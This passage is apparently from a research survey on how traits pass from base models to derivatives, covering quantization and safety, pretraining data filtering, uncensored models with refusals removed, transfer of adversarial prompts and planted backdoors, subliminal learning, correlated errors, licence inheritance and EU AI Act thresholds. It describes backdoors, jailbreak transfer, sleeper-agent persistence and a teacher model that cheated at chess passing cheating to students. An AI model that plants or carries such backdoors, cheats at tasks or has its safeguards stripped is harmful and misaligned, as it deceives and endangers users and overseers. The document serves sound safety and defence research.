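Quantization adds only small rounding errors to the weights, but it can still affect refusals. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) warns that even undirected changes, such as rounding or random noise, may weaken safety training. *Silent Alarm* (2026) reports that quantization usually makes a model less safe but occasionally strengthens refusals, and that moderate 4-bit compression sometimes preserves or improves trustworthiness compared with coarser compression.

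A user can't rely on a quantized copy's general performance to reveal a loss of safety, according to the title of *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026). Developers can also use quantization to repair a model's safety. *Q-realign* (2026) adjusts the quantization settings so that the model again separates harmful requests from harmless ones. This took under 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card for a fine-tuned model with seven billion weights.

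### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pre-training

Refusals hide knowledge that the model still has. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it by removing the relevant documents before pre-training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 6.9-billion-weight models, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Its stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which amounted to 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pre-training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage.

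The filtered models scored low on questions about the removed subject and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pre-training, typically fail within a few hundred steps. However, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' pre-training data, so the experiment does not show that filtering would stop someone with far more data and computing power.

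O'Brien and colleagues also report that a filtered model can use dangerous information that it receives in a prompt or from a search tool, and that none of the defences they tried withstood retraining combined with supplied documents. Their models were small and had no chat training. Filtering suits harms that depend on specialised knowledge, but it can't train a model to refuse requests.

Later work casts some doubt on how durable filtering is. *DETER* (2026) used ordinary medical text as a harmless stand-in. After 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, a filtered model with about a billion weights predicted such text as well as an unfiltered one. Training the model against medical text during pre-training raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens. The measure probably explains part of the gap between 100,000 tokens and O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million, since a model can get better at predicting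 medical text by picking up its vocabulary and style, without learning enough to answer hard questions.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning closed part of the gap that filtering had left in protein models. Missing knowledge may not fully explain why the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted retraining. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that rescaling some of those models' weights, without changing what the models compute, altered which one recovered fastest. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called filtering more robust than other safeguards for open-weight models, but described the whole set of techniques as immature.

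### Derivatives with the refusals removed on purpose

Some developers deliberately remove a parent model's refusals and advertise the result as uncensored. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 such models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges. Together they make up less than 0.5% of the models on Hugging Face. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies.

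The number is growing quickly. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models of one such type in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. The 2026 figure is higher than 10a Labs' count of originals, probably because the listing includes copies.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used different criteria and found 11,598 uncensored models, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. A typical one has far fewer, because a few very popular models raise the average. The tenth most downloaded had 2.56 million. Hugging Face had marked only 16.5% of the models as not suitable for all audiences. None of the Hub's four relation labels identifies uncensored models, so in a derivation graph they look like any other fine-tune or quantization. Someone choosing models to merge has to rely on each model's name and card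 to tell whether it is uncensored.

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), even unmodified models complied with an average of 19.2% of unsafe requests, and the modified versions complied with substantially more.

### What a parent's safety evaluation tells a user of its child

A parent model's refusal rate doesn't show how often its child will refuse, because the child may have lost some of that behavior in fine-tuning or merging. The parent's results on tests of dangerous knowledge are a better guide to what the child knows, because a short fine-tune on an unrelated subject is unlikely to add or erase much of that knowledge. If a parent has dangerous knowledge but refuses to share it, the safest assumption is that the child has the same knowledge and may refuse less often.

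Evaluation results carry over better between models from the same developer. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) finds that refusal behaviour stays fairly stable within families such as Llama and Qwen, even across generations, and attributes this to the safety goals of their post-training. A third party who fine-tunes one of these models may not share those goals.

Users therefore need to test the child itself, preferably alongside its parent and under the same conditions. A single run of each is not enough to detect a small change. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned models and found that safety scores shifted, often substantially, with the random seed used in training and the amount of randomness in the model's word choice.

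The test should also resemble the child model's intended use. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But it refused none of the prompts designed to elicit unfair lending, and 96% of its answers to them justified decisions by characteristics such as sex or religion. The parent had refused only 8% of those prompts and had given such justifications in 67% of its answers. The percentages suggest that the test had just 24 prompts, so the difference in refusals may be only two answers. Fine-tuning made the model worse, but the parent was already unfit for lending decisions, which its 91.5% refusal rate on general harmful requests did not show.

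## Which flaws do derived models inherit from their base?

Fine-tuned models can inherit their base model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts. They can also inherit planted backdoors and some biases, especially where the new training data does not cover them. But models with no common ancestor also make many of the same mistakes, so a shared flaw is not always inherited.

### Weaknesses to adversarial prompts

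An adversarial prompt is a request worded to make a model answer something it would normally refuse. Anyone can download an open base model and search for such prompts in private, while a company's fine-tune of that model may be available only through a monitored service. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether prompts found on the base also work on its fine-tunes.

In one experiment, several well-known chat models were fine-tuned on five public datasets of general instructions, code and mathematics. The fine-tunes still refused nearly all plainly worded harmful requests, so the experiment did not only measure the loss of refusals described earlier. Prompts tuned on a fine-tune's base model worked better than prompts tuned on unrelated models.

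In their tests on one standard set of harmful requests, a common attack succeeded against fine-tunes of seven base models about 24% of the time when tuned on their own base, and about 10% when tuned on two other models. The eighth base, Llama 2 7B, was one of those two models, and the supposedly general prompts tuned on the pair succeeded against its fine-tunes 38% of the time, more than in any other family. Tuning the attack directly on the seven bases' fine-tunes raised its success rate against them to about 56%. As a rough measure of the effect, this attack therefore succeeded a little under half as often with access to the parent as with access to the target.

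Tan and colleagues trained each fine-tuned model for only one pass over its data. A model that differs from its base as much as CodeLlama does from Llama 2 may inherit less from it.

Models from the same developer do not necessarily share flaws. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that adversarial prompts tuned on the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion-weight version, and vice versa. Meta trained both models, but neither was built from the other's weights.

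### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) tested whether backdoors in image classifiers outlast fine-tuning. They added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained a base model on the result. They then adapted it to other tasks using pictures without the square. When test pictures contained the square, the adapted models still misclassified them more often than models adapted from a clean base did.

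A very simple model shows why. Suppose a classifier multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results, and the second input is 1 if the yellow square is present and 0 otherwise. Each training step changes a weight by an amount proportional to

error × input

Fine-tuning does not correct a flaw that its data never triggers. If no training picture contains the square, for example, the second input is always 0, so its weight never changes, however long the training lasts.

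In a deep network, the same weights handle many features at once, so training on other pictures can partly erase the backdoor. This probably explains why the backdoor was weaker when Salman and colleagues retrained every layer than when they retrained only the last. When they also added the square at random to pictures of every class in the new data, retraining every layer removed the backdoor, but retraining only the last layer did not. A developer can use this method only if they know the trigger.

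The evidence for language models is less direct. Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that backdoors in language models could persist through safety training. Safety training differs from a customer's fine-tuning, but both start from the weights that contain the backdoor.

Knowing a model's base can help a defender find a backdoor without any examples of its trigger. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tune's and look for the main patterns in the difference. They record the range of strengths with which ordinary conversations activate each pattern, then flag any input that falls outside that range.

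Zhong and Raghunathan tested the detector on nine combinations of trigger and training method. In eight of them, it flagged at least 93% of the conversations that contained a trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. They attribute the lower rate to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary conversations, and they got a much better result with different words. On five models with backdoors planted during reinforcement learning, the detector caught 99% to 100% of triggered prompts, while a leading black-box method caught between 0.3% and 32% at a similar false-alarm rate.

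Without the base model's weights, backdoor detection ranged from perfect on some models to almost random on others. This is why Ogawa and colleagues give backdoor defence as a reason to reconstruct lineages.

However, the method finds only what fine-tuning added. If the backdoor is already in the base, subtracting the base's weights hides it. An auditor could subtract an earlier ancestor's weights instead, which would cover more generations but also include more harmless changes. This would not work for a backdoor in a root model, which has no ancestor.

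### Bias

Salman and colleagues found that models can inherit ordinary biases in the same way as planted ones. They trained a model to judge whether faces were old or young, using pictures in which the men were mostly old and the women mostly young. After fine-tuning on equal numbers of old and young women, the model was still more likely to call a man old. They also found inherited biases that nobody had planted. ImageNet contains tennis balls, and a yellow circle still skewed the predictions of models adapted from ImageNet to a dataset without tennis balls, but not those of models trained from scratch on that dataset.

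Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about language. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, to guess people's occupations from online biographies and to detect toxic comments. Before fine-tuning, they altered the base model's biases by adding noise to its weights, applying a debiasing method, or skipping pre-training. The bias of the finished classifiers hardly changed. Even after debiasing, the occupation classifier was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she".

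The fine-tuning data explained much more of the classifier's bias than the base model did. A 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the classifier's relative accuracy on women in that occupation. Reducing the base model's bias by as much as the debiasing method did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%. Balancing the numbers of men and women in the fine-tuning data did not fix the problem, because men's and women's biographies were still worded differently.

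The two results are compatible. Salman and colleagues' new data was mostly unrelated to the bias, so the fine-tuned model kept it. Steed and colleagues' biographies contained the same stereotypes as the pre-training text, so the classifier could learn them again whatever the base was like. Either a biased base or biased fine-tuning data can therefore be enough to make a derived model biased, even if the other is clean.

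Newer work on chat models points to a larger role for the base. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which mentioning an irrelevant number shifts the answer. They fine-tuned two pre-trained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each model's instruction data, three times with different random seeds. Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data. The pattern also held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral fine-tuned by others. But OLMo and T5 have different architectures and different pre-training data, so the main experiment doesn't show which of these matters.

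*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tracked bias in a single model, Olmo 3 7B, through four stages of training. One component of the bias was already at 9.8% after pre-training and stayed close to that level. Another component grew at every later stage, and the first round of fine-tuning alone roughly doubled total bias from 17.8%.

*Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) instead concludes that biases in models fine-tuned on books come mainly from the fine-tuning data, but the starting model evidently affected its results too. After fine-tuning, Llama 3 70B mentioned Christianity and Islam less often than before, while Google's Gemini mentioned both more often.

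### Political restrictions

Chinese chat models tend to follow their government's position on sensitive subjects, and many developers outside China build on these models. Zhong and Raghunathan report that Qwen 2.5 follows the government's position on questions such as Taiwan. They also used their method to compare the 7B chat model with its pre-trained version. Six of the about 1,120 patterns they found concerned politics, mostly Chinese political essays, while they found no political patterns for the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B. They take this as a sign that Alibaba's chat training included Chinese political material.

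If so, it matters which Qwen model a developer starts from. A fine-tune of the chat model starts with everything Alibaba's chat training added. A fine-tune of the pre-trained model doesn't, but it may still have learned from one-sided text in pre-training. The evidence is thin, because the number of political patterns in a model doesn't reliably show what it was trained on. Political content made up about 2% to 4% of OLMo's chat training data but produced no political patterns.

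Zhong and Raghunathan did not test whether later fine-tunes of Qwen keep these positions. Outright refusals to discuss a subject may well weaken, since general instruction training reduced other refusals in every model Seth and colleagues tested. A slanted account of history is more like a bias, and training on unrelated material such as chemistry would probably not change it. A developer can check by asking the fine-tune and its parent the same political questions in both Chinese and English.

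### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated data. They called this subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on these numbers then named owls as its favourite animal more often. This worked when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not, for example, when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

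The proposed explanation is that a student with the same starting weights as its teacher tends to move in the teacher's direction, whatever it is imitating. To see how this could happen, suppose a model has two weights, multiplies each by an input, and adds the results. A request for numbers has the inputs (1, 1), and a question about owls has (0, 1).

- The base model has weights (1, 2), so it answers 3 to the number request and 2 to the owl question.
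- The teacher's love of owls has raised its second weight, giving (1, 3). It answers 4 and 3.
- A student that starts from the base and learns to imitate the teacher's number answer has an error of 1. A small training step of 0.1 × error × input moves its weights to (1.1, 2.1). Its answer to the owl question rises from 2 to 2.1, although it has seen no data about owls.
- A student from another base, with weights (5, 1), answers 6 to the number request, which is too high. The same rule moves it to (4.8, 0.8), and its answer to the owl question falls from 1 to 0.8.

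In general, if τ is the change that made the teacher, x is the input and η is the step size, the first student's step is η(τ · x)x. Its overlap with the teacher's change is

η(τ · x)² ≥ 0

This can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. If the student and teacher have different bases, the error also includes the difference between those bases, which can push the student toward the teacher or away from it.

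Later experiments mostly support the idea that a shared base matters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass on a liking for cats, dogs or tigers between OLMo and Qwen, in both directions, and found no transfer. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed that a shared base is not strictly necessary. They trained thousands of small students on number sequences and counted the runs in which the student favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. The table gives these counts and, for those runs, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal.

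| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights but different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models occurred but was usually small. It can happen partly because some of the signal lies in how often the teacher uses each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, Pythia students whose teacher was the same model still picked up 40% to 92% of the preference.

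The advantage of a shared base disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from finished text. These probabilities include animal names, so the signal is less hidden. In one test between two sizes of Pythia, almost nothing passed from the smaller model to the larger when the training signal excluded animal names.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that traits more worrying than a fondness for owls can pass between models with the same base. In one experiment, the teacher had a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and never on the others. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a chess task, and its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9%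 for the original model. Both results relied on training the students on the teacher's probabilities. When students were trained on finished text alone, passing on the backdoor took 50 times as much data, and the rate of French answers to prompts with a woman's name peaked at 17%.

In one experiment, a Qwen student's letter-counting score rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% after it trained on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student built on a different base, Nvidia's Nemotron, scored 9.5%, about the same as its control, although it could learn the task from direct examples.

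The effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it vanished when they trained all of a model's weights instead of an adapter. Tang and colleagues did produce it with full fine-tuning, but in a model with only 160 million weights. The effect also depended on the wording of the test. One of Nief and colleagues' student models named wolves 50% of the time when its instructions matched those used in training and 13% when it had no instructions, compared with 9% before training.

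Subliminal learning can pass hidden traits between two fine-tunes of the same base, even if the derivation graph has no arrow between them. This could happen when a developer fine-tunes Qwen on text written by someone else's Qwen fine-tune. Hidden traits pass most easily between models that share a base, so the risk is probably lower for DeepSeek-R1's distilled versions, which do not share R1's base.

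### Shared mistakes

If many organisations rely on models with the same flaws, they will make the same mistakes at the same time. Kleinberg and Raghavan described a version of this worry in 2021 under the name algorithmic monoculture. Suppose several employers can each use their own judgement or a shared hiring algorithm that is slightly more accurate. Each does better by choosing the algorithm, but they can all end up with worse hires because they no longer correct for each other's errors. Good applicants are also more likely to be rejected by every employer. If three employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, the share rejected by all three is 0.1% if their errors are independent and 10% if they use the same model.

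In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard to measure how independent the models' errors were. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%.

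Models that share wrong answers more often than random choice would predict are not necessarily related, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000, and on one question all 37 gave the same wrong answer. Such questions may be misleading or have incorrect official answers, and neither problem is related to ancestry.

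Kim and colleagues' analysis suggests that sharing a developer and an architecture explains only part of the agreement between models. On the Hugging Face data, two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures chose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time. A shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture added 7.6, for a total of about 54%. These two factors therefore account for about a third of the agreement above chance. The figures do not isolate ancestry, since two laboratories can train the same architecture from scratch. A better test would compare models that share a root with models that share only an architecture.

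More accurate models also agreed more often when wrong, even if they came from different developers. Shared training data could explain this, since most large models learn from much the same web pages. PhyloLM's family trees support this explanation, because they grouped unrelated models trained on Common Crawl. Errors in the answer key could also contribute, because the best models would all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. The evidence suggests that shared data and difficult questions are larger causes than shared weights, though it cannot fully separate their effects.

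Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 employers chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the figure overstates the harm. According to another analysis that Kim and colleagues cite, monoculture can help applicants on average, because those who receive offers have more employers to choose from.

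Taking a vote among several models is a weaker safeguard than it seems. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models would have lowered the vote's accuracy even without these shared errors, but for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, and the vote missed some of these.

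Correlated errors also distort automatic grading, in which one model, the judge, grades another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than the judge, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. Sometimes they overrated models from their own developer much more. A team that tests a Qwen fine-tune with a Qwen judge should therefore check a sample of the grades by hand.

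## Which licence terms and legal duties pass from a base model to its derivatives?

A base model's licence usually applies to everyone who uses a model made from it, however many generations later. Legal duties pass on less consistently. Under the European Union's AI Act, very few fine-tuners take on the duties of a model developer, while bills before the US Congress would extend bans on Chinese models to their derivatives.

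### How a licence reaches later generations

A fine-tuned model's weights are θ + Δ, where θ is the base model's weights and Δ is the changes from further training. The fine-tune's maker can set terms for Δ, but can pass on no more rights over θ than the base model's owner granted. Anyone who downloads the fine-tune gets θ and Δ already added together, so they need permission for both. If the fine-tune is itself fine-tuned, the new weights are θ + Δ₁ + Δ₂, and anyone who downloads them needs permission for all three parts.

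An adapter file contains only the changes to the base model's weights, so its maker can publish it without distributing the weights themselves. Users still have to follow the base model's licence terms. Whether those terms also cover the adapter file depends on how the licence defines a derivative.

This reasoning assumes that copyright protects weights. That is legally uncertain, because an algorithm sets the weights and copyright generally protects human authorship. If copyright doesn't protect weights, a licence is only a contract with the people who accepted it. Someone who found a re-uploaded copy and never saw the terms might be free to ignore them. Developers can reduce this risk by requiring everyone who passes on the model to include the agreement.

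### What the main licences require

The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers many Qwen models, places few conditions on later developers. Anyone who publishes a modified version must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. They can put their own terms on their changes, so a company can sell a fine-tune of an Apache model.

Meta's and Google's licences add further conditions. Laufer and colleagues quote Google's 2025 Gemma terms, which require developers to give every recipient of a derivative a copy of the agreement. The agreement also prohibits some uses, such as sexual chatbots.

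| Licence | What a published derivative must carry | Extra conditions for large companies |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | The licence, existing notices and a statement of changes | None |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta's agreement and notice, "Built with Llama", and a model name that starts with "Llama" | A separate licence if they had over 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model |
| Gemma (2025 terms) | Google's agreement, including its limits on use | None |
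| Kimi K2 | The copyright and permission notice | "Kimi K2" on the screen of large commercial products |
| Kimi K3 | The copyright and permission notice | "Kimi K3" on the screen of large commercial products, and a separate agreement for some hosting businesses |

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 under the permissive MIT licence with one added condition. A commercial product that uses the model or a derivative of it must prominently display the model's name if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Software whose users must display its maker's name is called badgeware, and Maffulli (2025) raised the clause on a mailing list about open-source licensing in *A new kind of badgeware license?*.

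The licence for Kimi K3 adds a second condition for companies that sell access to models. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that Moonshot no longer calls the licence "modified MIT" and describes the model as open weight, not open source.

Suppose a hospital publishes a medical fine-tune of Kimi K3, and a cloud company with $25 million in annual revenue wants to sell access to it. Moonshot AI's published terms require the cloud company to get a separate agreement from Moonshot first, because its revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. This threshold applies to the combined revenue of the company and its affiliates, so the company needs the agreement even if the medical model earns only $1,000.

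An app maker that builds the same fine-tune into a single feature doesn't need an agreement, but it must display "Kimi K3" if the app passes the user or revenue threshold. Neither requirement applies to purely internal use or to use through Moonshot's own products and certified partners.

The cloud company may never have dealt with Moonshot or downloaded the original model. If the hospital's model card doesn't list the parent model, the company could easily break the terms without knowing it.

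Licences can also define a derivative more broadly than a derivation graph does. The Gemma terms cover models trained on Gemma's outputs to behave like Gemma, and the Llama 3.1 naming rule covers models trained on Llama's outputs. Distillation can therefore pass on a legal duty. The Kimi K3 licence does not define "derivative works", so it is unclear whether a model trained only on K3's outputs counts as one.

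### What uploaders declare

In Laufer and colleagues' data on Hugging Face, parent and child models declare different licences on 14.98% of 320,065 parent-child links. For each pair of common licences, the team checked which direction of change was more frequent. They then looked for the ordering of 20 licences that matched as many of these directions as possible.

The best ordering fits 132 of the 140 directions (94%) and 84% of the individual changes. Some ordering will always fit at least half of the directions, because if one fits fewer than half, its reverse fits more than half. But 94% is far above what random changes would produce.

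The ordering generally runs from restrictive to permissive licences. Gemma's licence comes first, followed by two of Llama's and two used for image generators. Apache 2.0 and most of the Creative Commons licences come later. But the Llama 3.3 licence comes after MIT, which has almost no conditions, and the GPL, which requires derivatives to stay under the same licence, is second to last. The MIT licence allows a change to the GPL, which adds conditions.

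Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action, but carelessness could produce much the same pattern. Apache and MIT make up over 60% of the licences declared on the Hub, so they are natural choices for someone who doesn't check the parent's terms.

Suppose that 1,000 models derive from Gemma and 1,000 from Apache-licensed bases, and that 15% of uploaders in each group ignore the parent's licence when choosing their own. If half of these uploaders choose Apache and 2% choose Gemma's licence, 75 Gemma derivatives would switch to Apache and three Apache derivatives would switch to Gemma's licence. This would look like a strong drift towards openness, even though none of these uploaders had weighed openness against legal risk.

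### When a changed label is a breach

When a model with a Gemma parent changes licence, it most often changes to Apache or MIT. If a developer publishes a full fine-tune of Gemma with only an Apache label, recipients don't receive Google's agreement and may reasonably think they can ignore its limits on use. Publishing the model this way breaks the terms Laufer and colleagues quote. Recipients may break them too, by using the model in ways that Google prohibits.

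A difference between a derivative's licence label and its parent's does not prove a breach. An MIT label on an adapter may correctly describe the adapter's own weights, which are the only ones in the file. The base's owner may have given the developer separate permission, or changed the base's licence since the developer downloaded it. The recorded parent may also be wrong.

Some model cards give the full licence terms only in their text, not in the licence label. DeepSeek, for example, released DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B under the MIT licence, but its documentation adds that the model derives from Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released under the Llama 3.1 licence. A study based only on the labels would count this as a change from a restrictive licence to a permissive one. Even with this disclosure, DeepSeek may not have followed every term. Meta's licence requires the derivative's name to start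 with "Llama", and this name has the word later on, although the two companies may have agreed otherwise.

The opposite mistake is also possible. A fine-tune can have the correct Llama label but leave out the agreement and the required notice.

### Missing licences and conflicts in software

Many models have no licence label. Uploaders normally declare a licence in the model card's metadata, but about a third of the models in Laufer and colleagues' data had no card. The share without a licence label must be higher, because a card can omit the licence.

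If copyright applies to a model released without a licence, only the copyright holder may copy or modify it by default. When someone fine-tunes an Apache model and releases the result without a licence, others can still use the original weights under Apache but have no clear permission to use the fine-tune's changes.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models into 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, developers dropped restrictive terms by choosing a permissive licence, a pattern the team calls systemic non-compliance.

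That may be too strong, because a program can load a model by name without containing its weights. A permissive licence on such a program covers the code and does not relicense the model. But it can still mislead users into assuming that the same terms cover everything the program runs. The team also built a prototype that compares nearly 200 licence clauses and can resolve 86.4% of the conflicts in applications.

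*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) finds at least one licence conflict in 52% of the supply chains behind software that uses language models. The most common conflicts arise from missing licences. In 23.5% of the conflicts between software and models, software with no licence used an Apache-licensed model. In 25.6% of those between models and datasets, an Apache-licensed model used a dataset with no licence.

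When a model's licence conflicts with its base model's, the conflict is usually between a permissive licence and a company's own AI licence, often because their rules on attribution, liability and patents differ slightly. An automatic check can find these conflicts only if the record names the right base model.

### A merge whose parents' terms conflict

Suppose two developers fine-tune the same Apache-licensed base model. The first publishes the result under CC BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that prohibits commercial use, and the second uses Apache 2.0. A merge of the two contains both developers' changes, so users have to follow both licences. The licences are compatible because users can follow both by using the merge only for non-commercial purposes and keeping the required notices.

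Suppose the second developer had chosen CC BY-SA 4.0 instead. This licence allows commercial use, and anyone who publishes an adapted version must release it under the same terms without adding restrictions. The first developer's terms would require the merge's maker to prohibit commercial use, but the second's would require the maker to allow it, so the maker couldn't publish the merge without breaking one parent's terms.

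Removing the conflicting part is rarely possible after a merge, because nearly every weight in a real merged model contains changes from both fine-tunes. The toy merge described earlier, with weights (2, 4), was simpler because each fine-tune had changed a different weight.

Someone who merges a model under a non-commercial licence with one under CC BY-SA can ask the developers for an exception, and only one of them has to agree. If the first model's developer allows commercial use, the merged model can be released under CC BY-SA. If the second model's developer waives the requirement to use the same licence terms, it can be released under a non-commercial licence.

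Another option is to publish only the merge's recipe, which lists the parents and their proportions but contains no weights. Users could then download the parents and merge them privately. They would avoid the rule on publishing adaptations, but the ban on commercial use would still apply.

A merge's metadata may not show the licences of all its parents. Laufer and colleagues found only one licence label per model, so a merge with three parents under three different licences has a single label, and users have to check each parent's licence themselves.

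### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider under EU law

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to document their models, inform companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training data, among other things. The Act therefore has to distinguish adapting a model from making a new one.

According to guidelines the European Commission (2025) published in July, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission gives the same threshold and says it expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

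The guidelines' annex offers two ways to estimate computing power, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's architecture. A common approximation of the second kind is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four to work out how the weights should change.

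For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

The threshold is a third of 7.2 × 10²³ operations, or 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning the whole model on a billion tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the fine-tuner would need 5,000 times as many tokens, or 5 trillion, to reach it.

An earlier draft of the guidelines was much stricter, with a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ operations, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The final guidelines use fixed thresholds only if the modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing power was used to train the original model. The law firm Freshfields gives these thresholds as a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk (the Act's category for the most powerful models) and a third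 of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Fine-tuning tokens needed for the 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 draft | 3 × 10²¹ | About 60 billion |
| Final version, original computing power unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | About 690 billion |
| Final version, original computing power known | 2.4 × 10²³ | 5 trillion |

The outcome can therefore depend on what the base model's developer disclosed, and a developer who starts from a poorly documented model may face the stricter test because the model's ancestry is unclear. Llama-SEA-LION's further training on 200 billion tokens took about 8.4 × 10²² operations for a model with 70 billion weights. That is 28 times the draft threshold and more than twice the fallback for an ordinary model. But if Meta trained the base model on 15 trillion tokens, it is only 4% of the threshold that applies when the compute used to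 train the base model is known.

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expected few current modifications to reach the threshold. That may already be changing as companies spend more on reinforcement learning. Cursor estimates that its training of Composer 2 took about three times as much computing power as went into the base model, or nine times the threshold. However, a model made for coding may not count as general-purpose.

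### What the threshold leaves out

Computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. Averaging two models with 8 billion weights each takes three operations per weight, or about 24 billion in total. That is about one ten-trillionth of the threshold worked out above, yet the merged model may behave quite differently from both parents. It is also unclear which parent's training computation should count as the original.

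Removing a model's refusals is similarly cheap. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says that stripping the safeguards from a powerful new Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars. A developer who did this would be far below the EU threshold, no matter how much more dangerous the model became.

The Commission could still, in principle, treat such a developer as a provider. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the one-third figure as an indicative criterion, and the legal test is whether the change is significant. But the FAQ presents the figure as the condition itself, so a small developer could reasonably conclude that the rule doesn't apply to it.

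A series of modifications can also exceed the one-third threshold in total, even if no single modification does. If three developers in turn each add 30% of the computing power used to train the root model, their additions total 90%.

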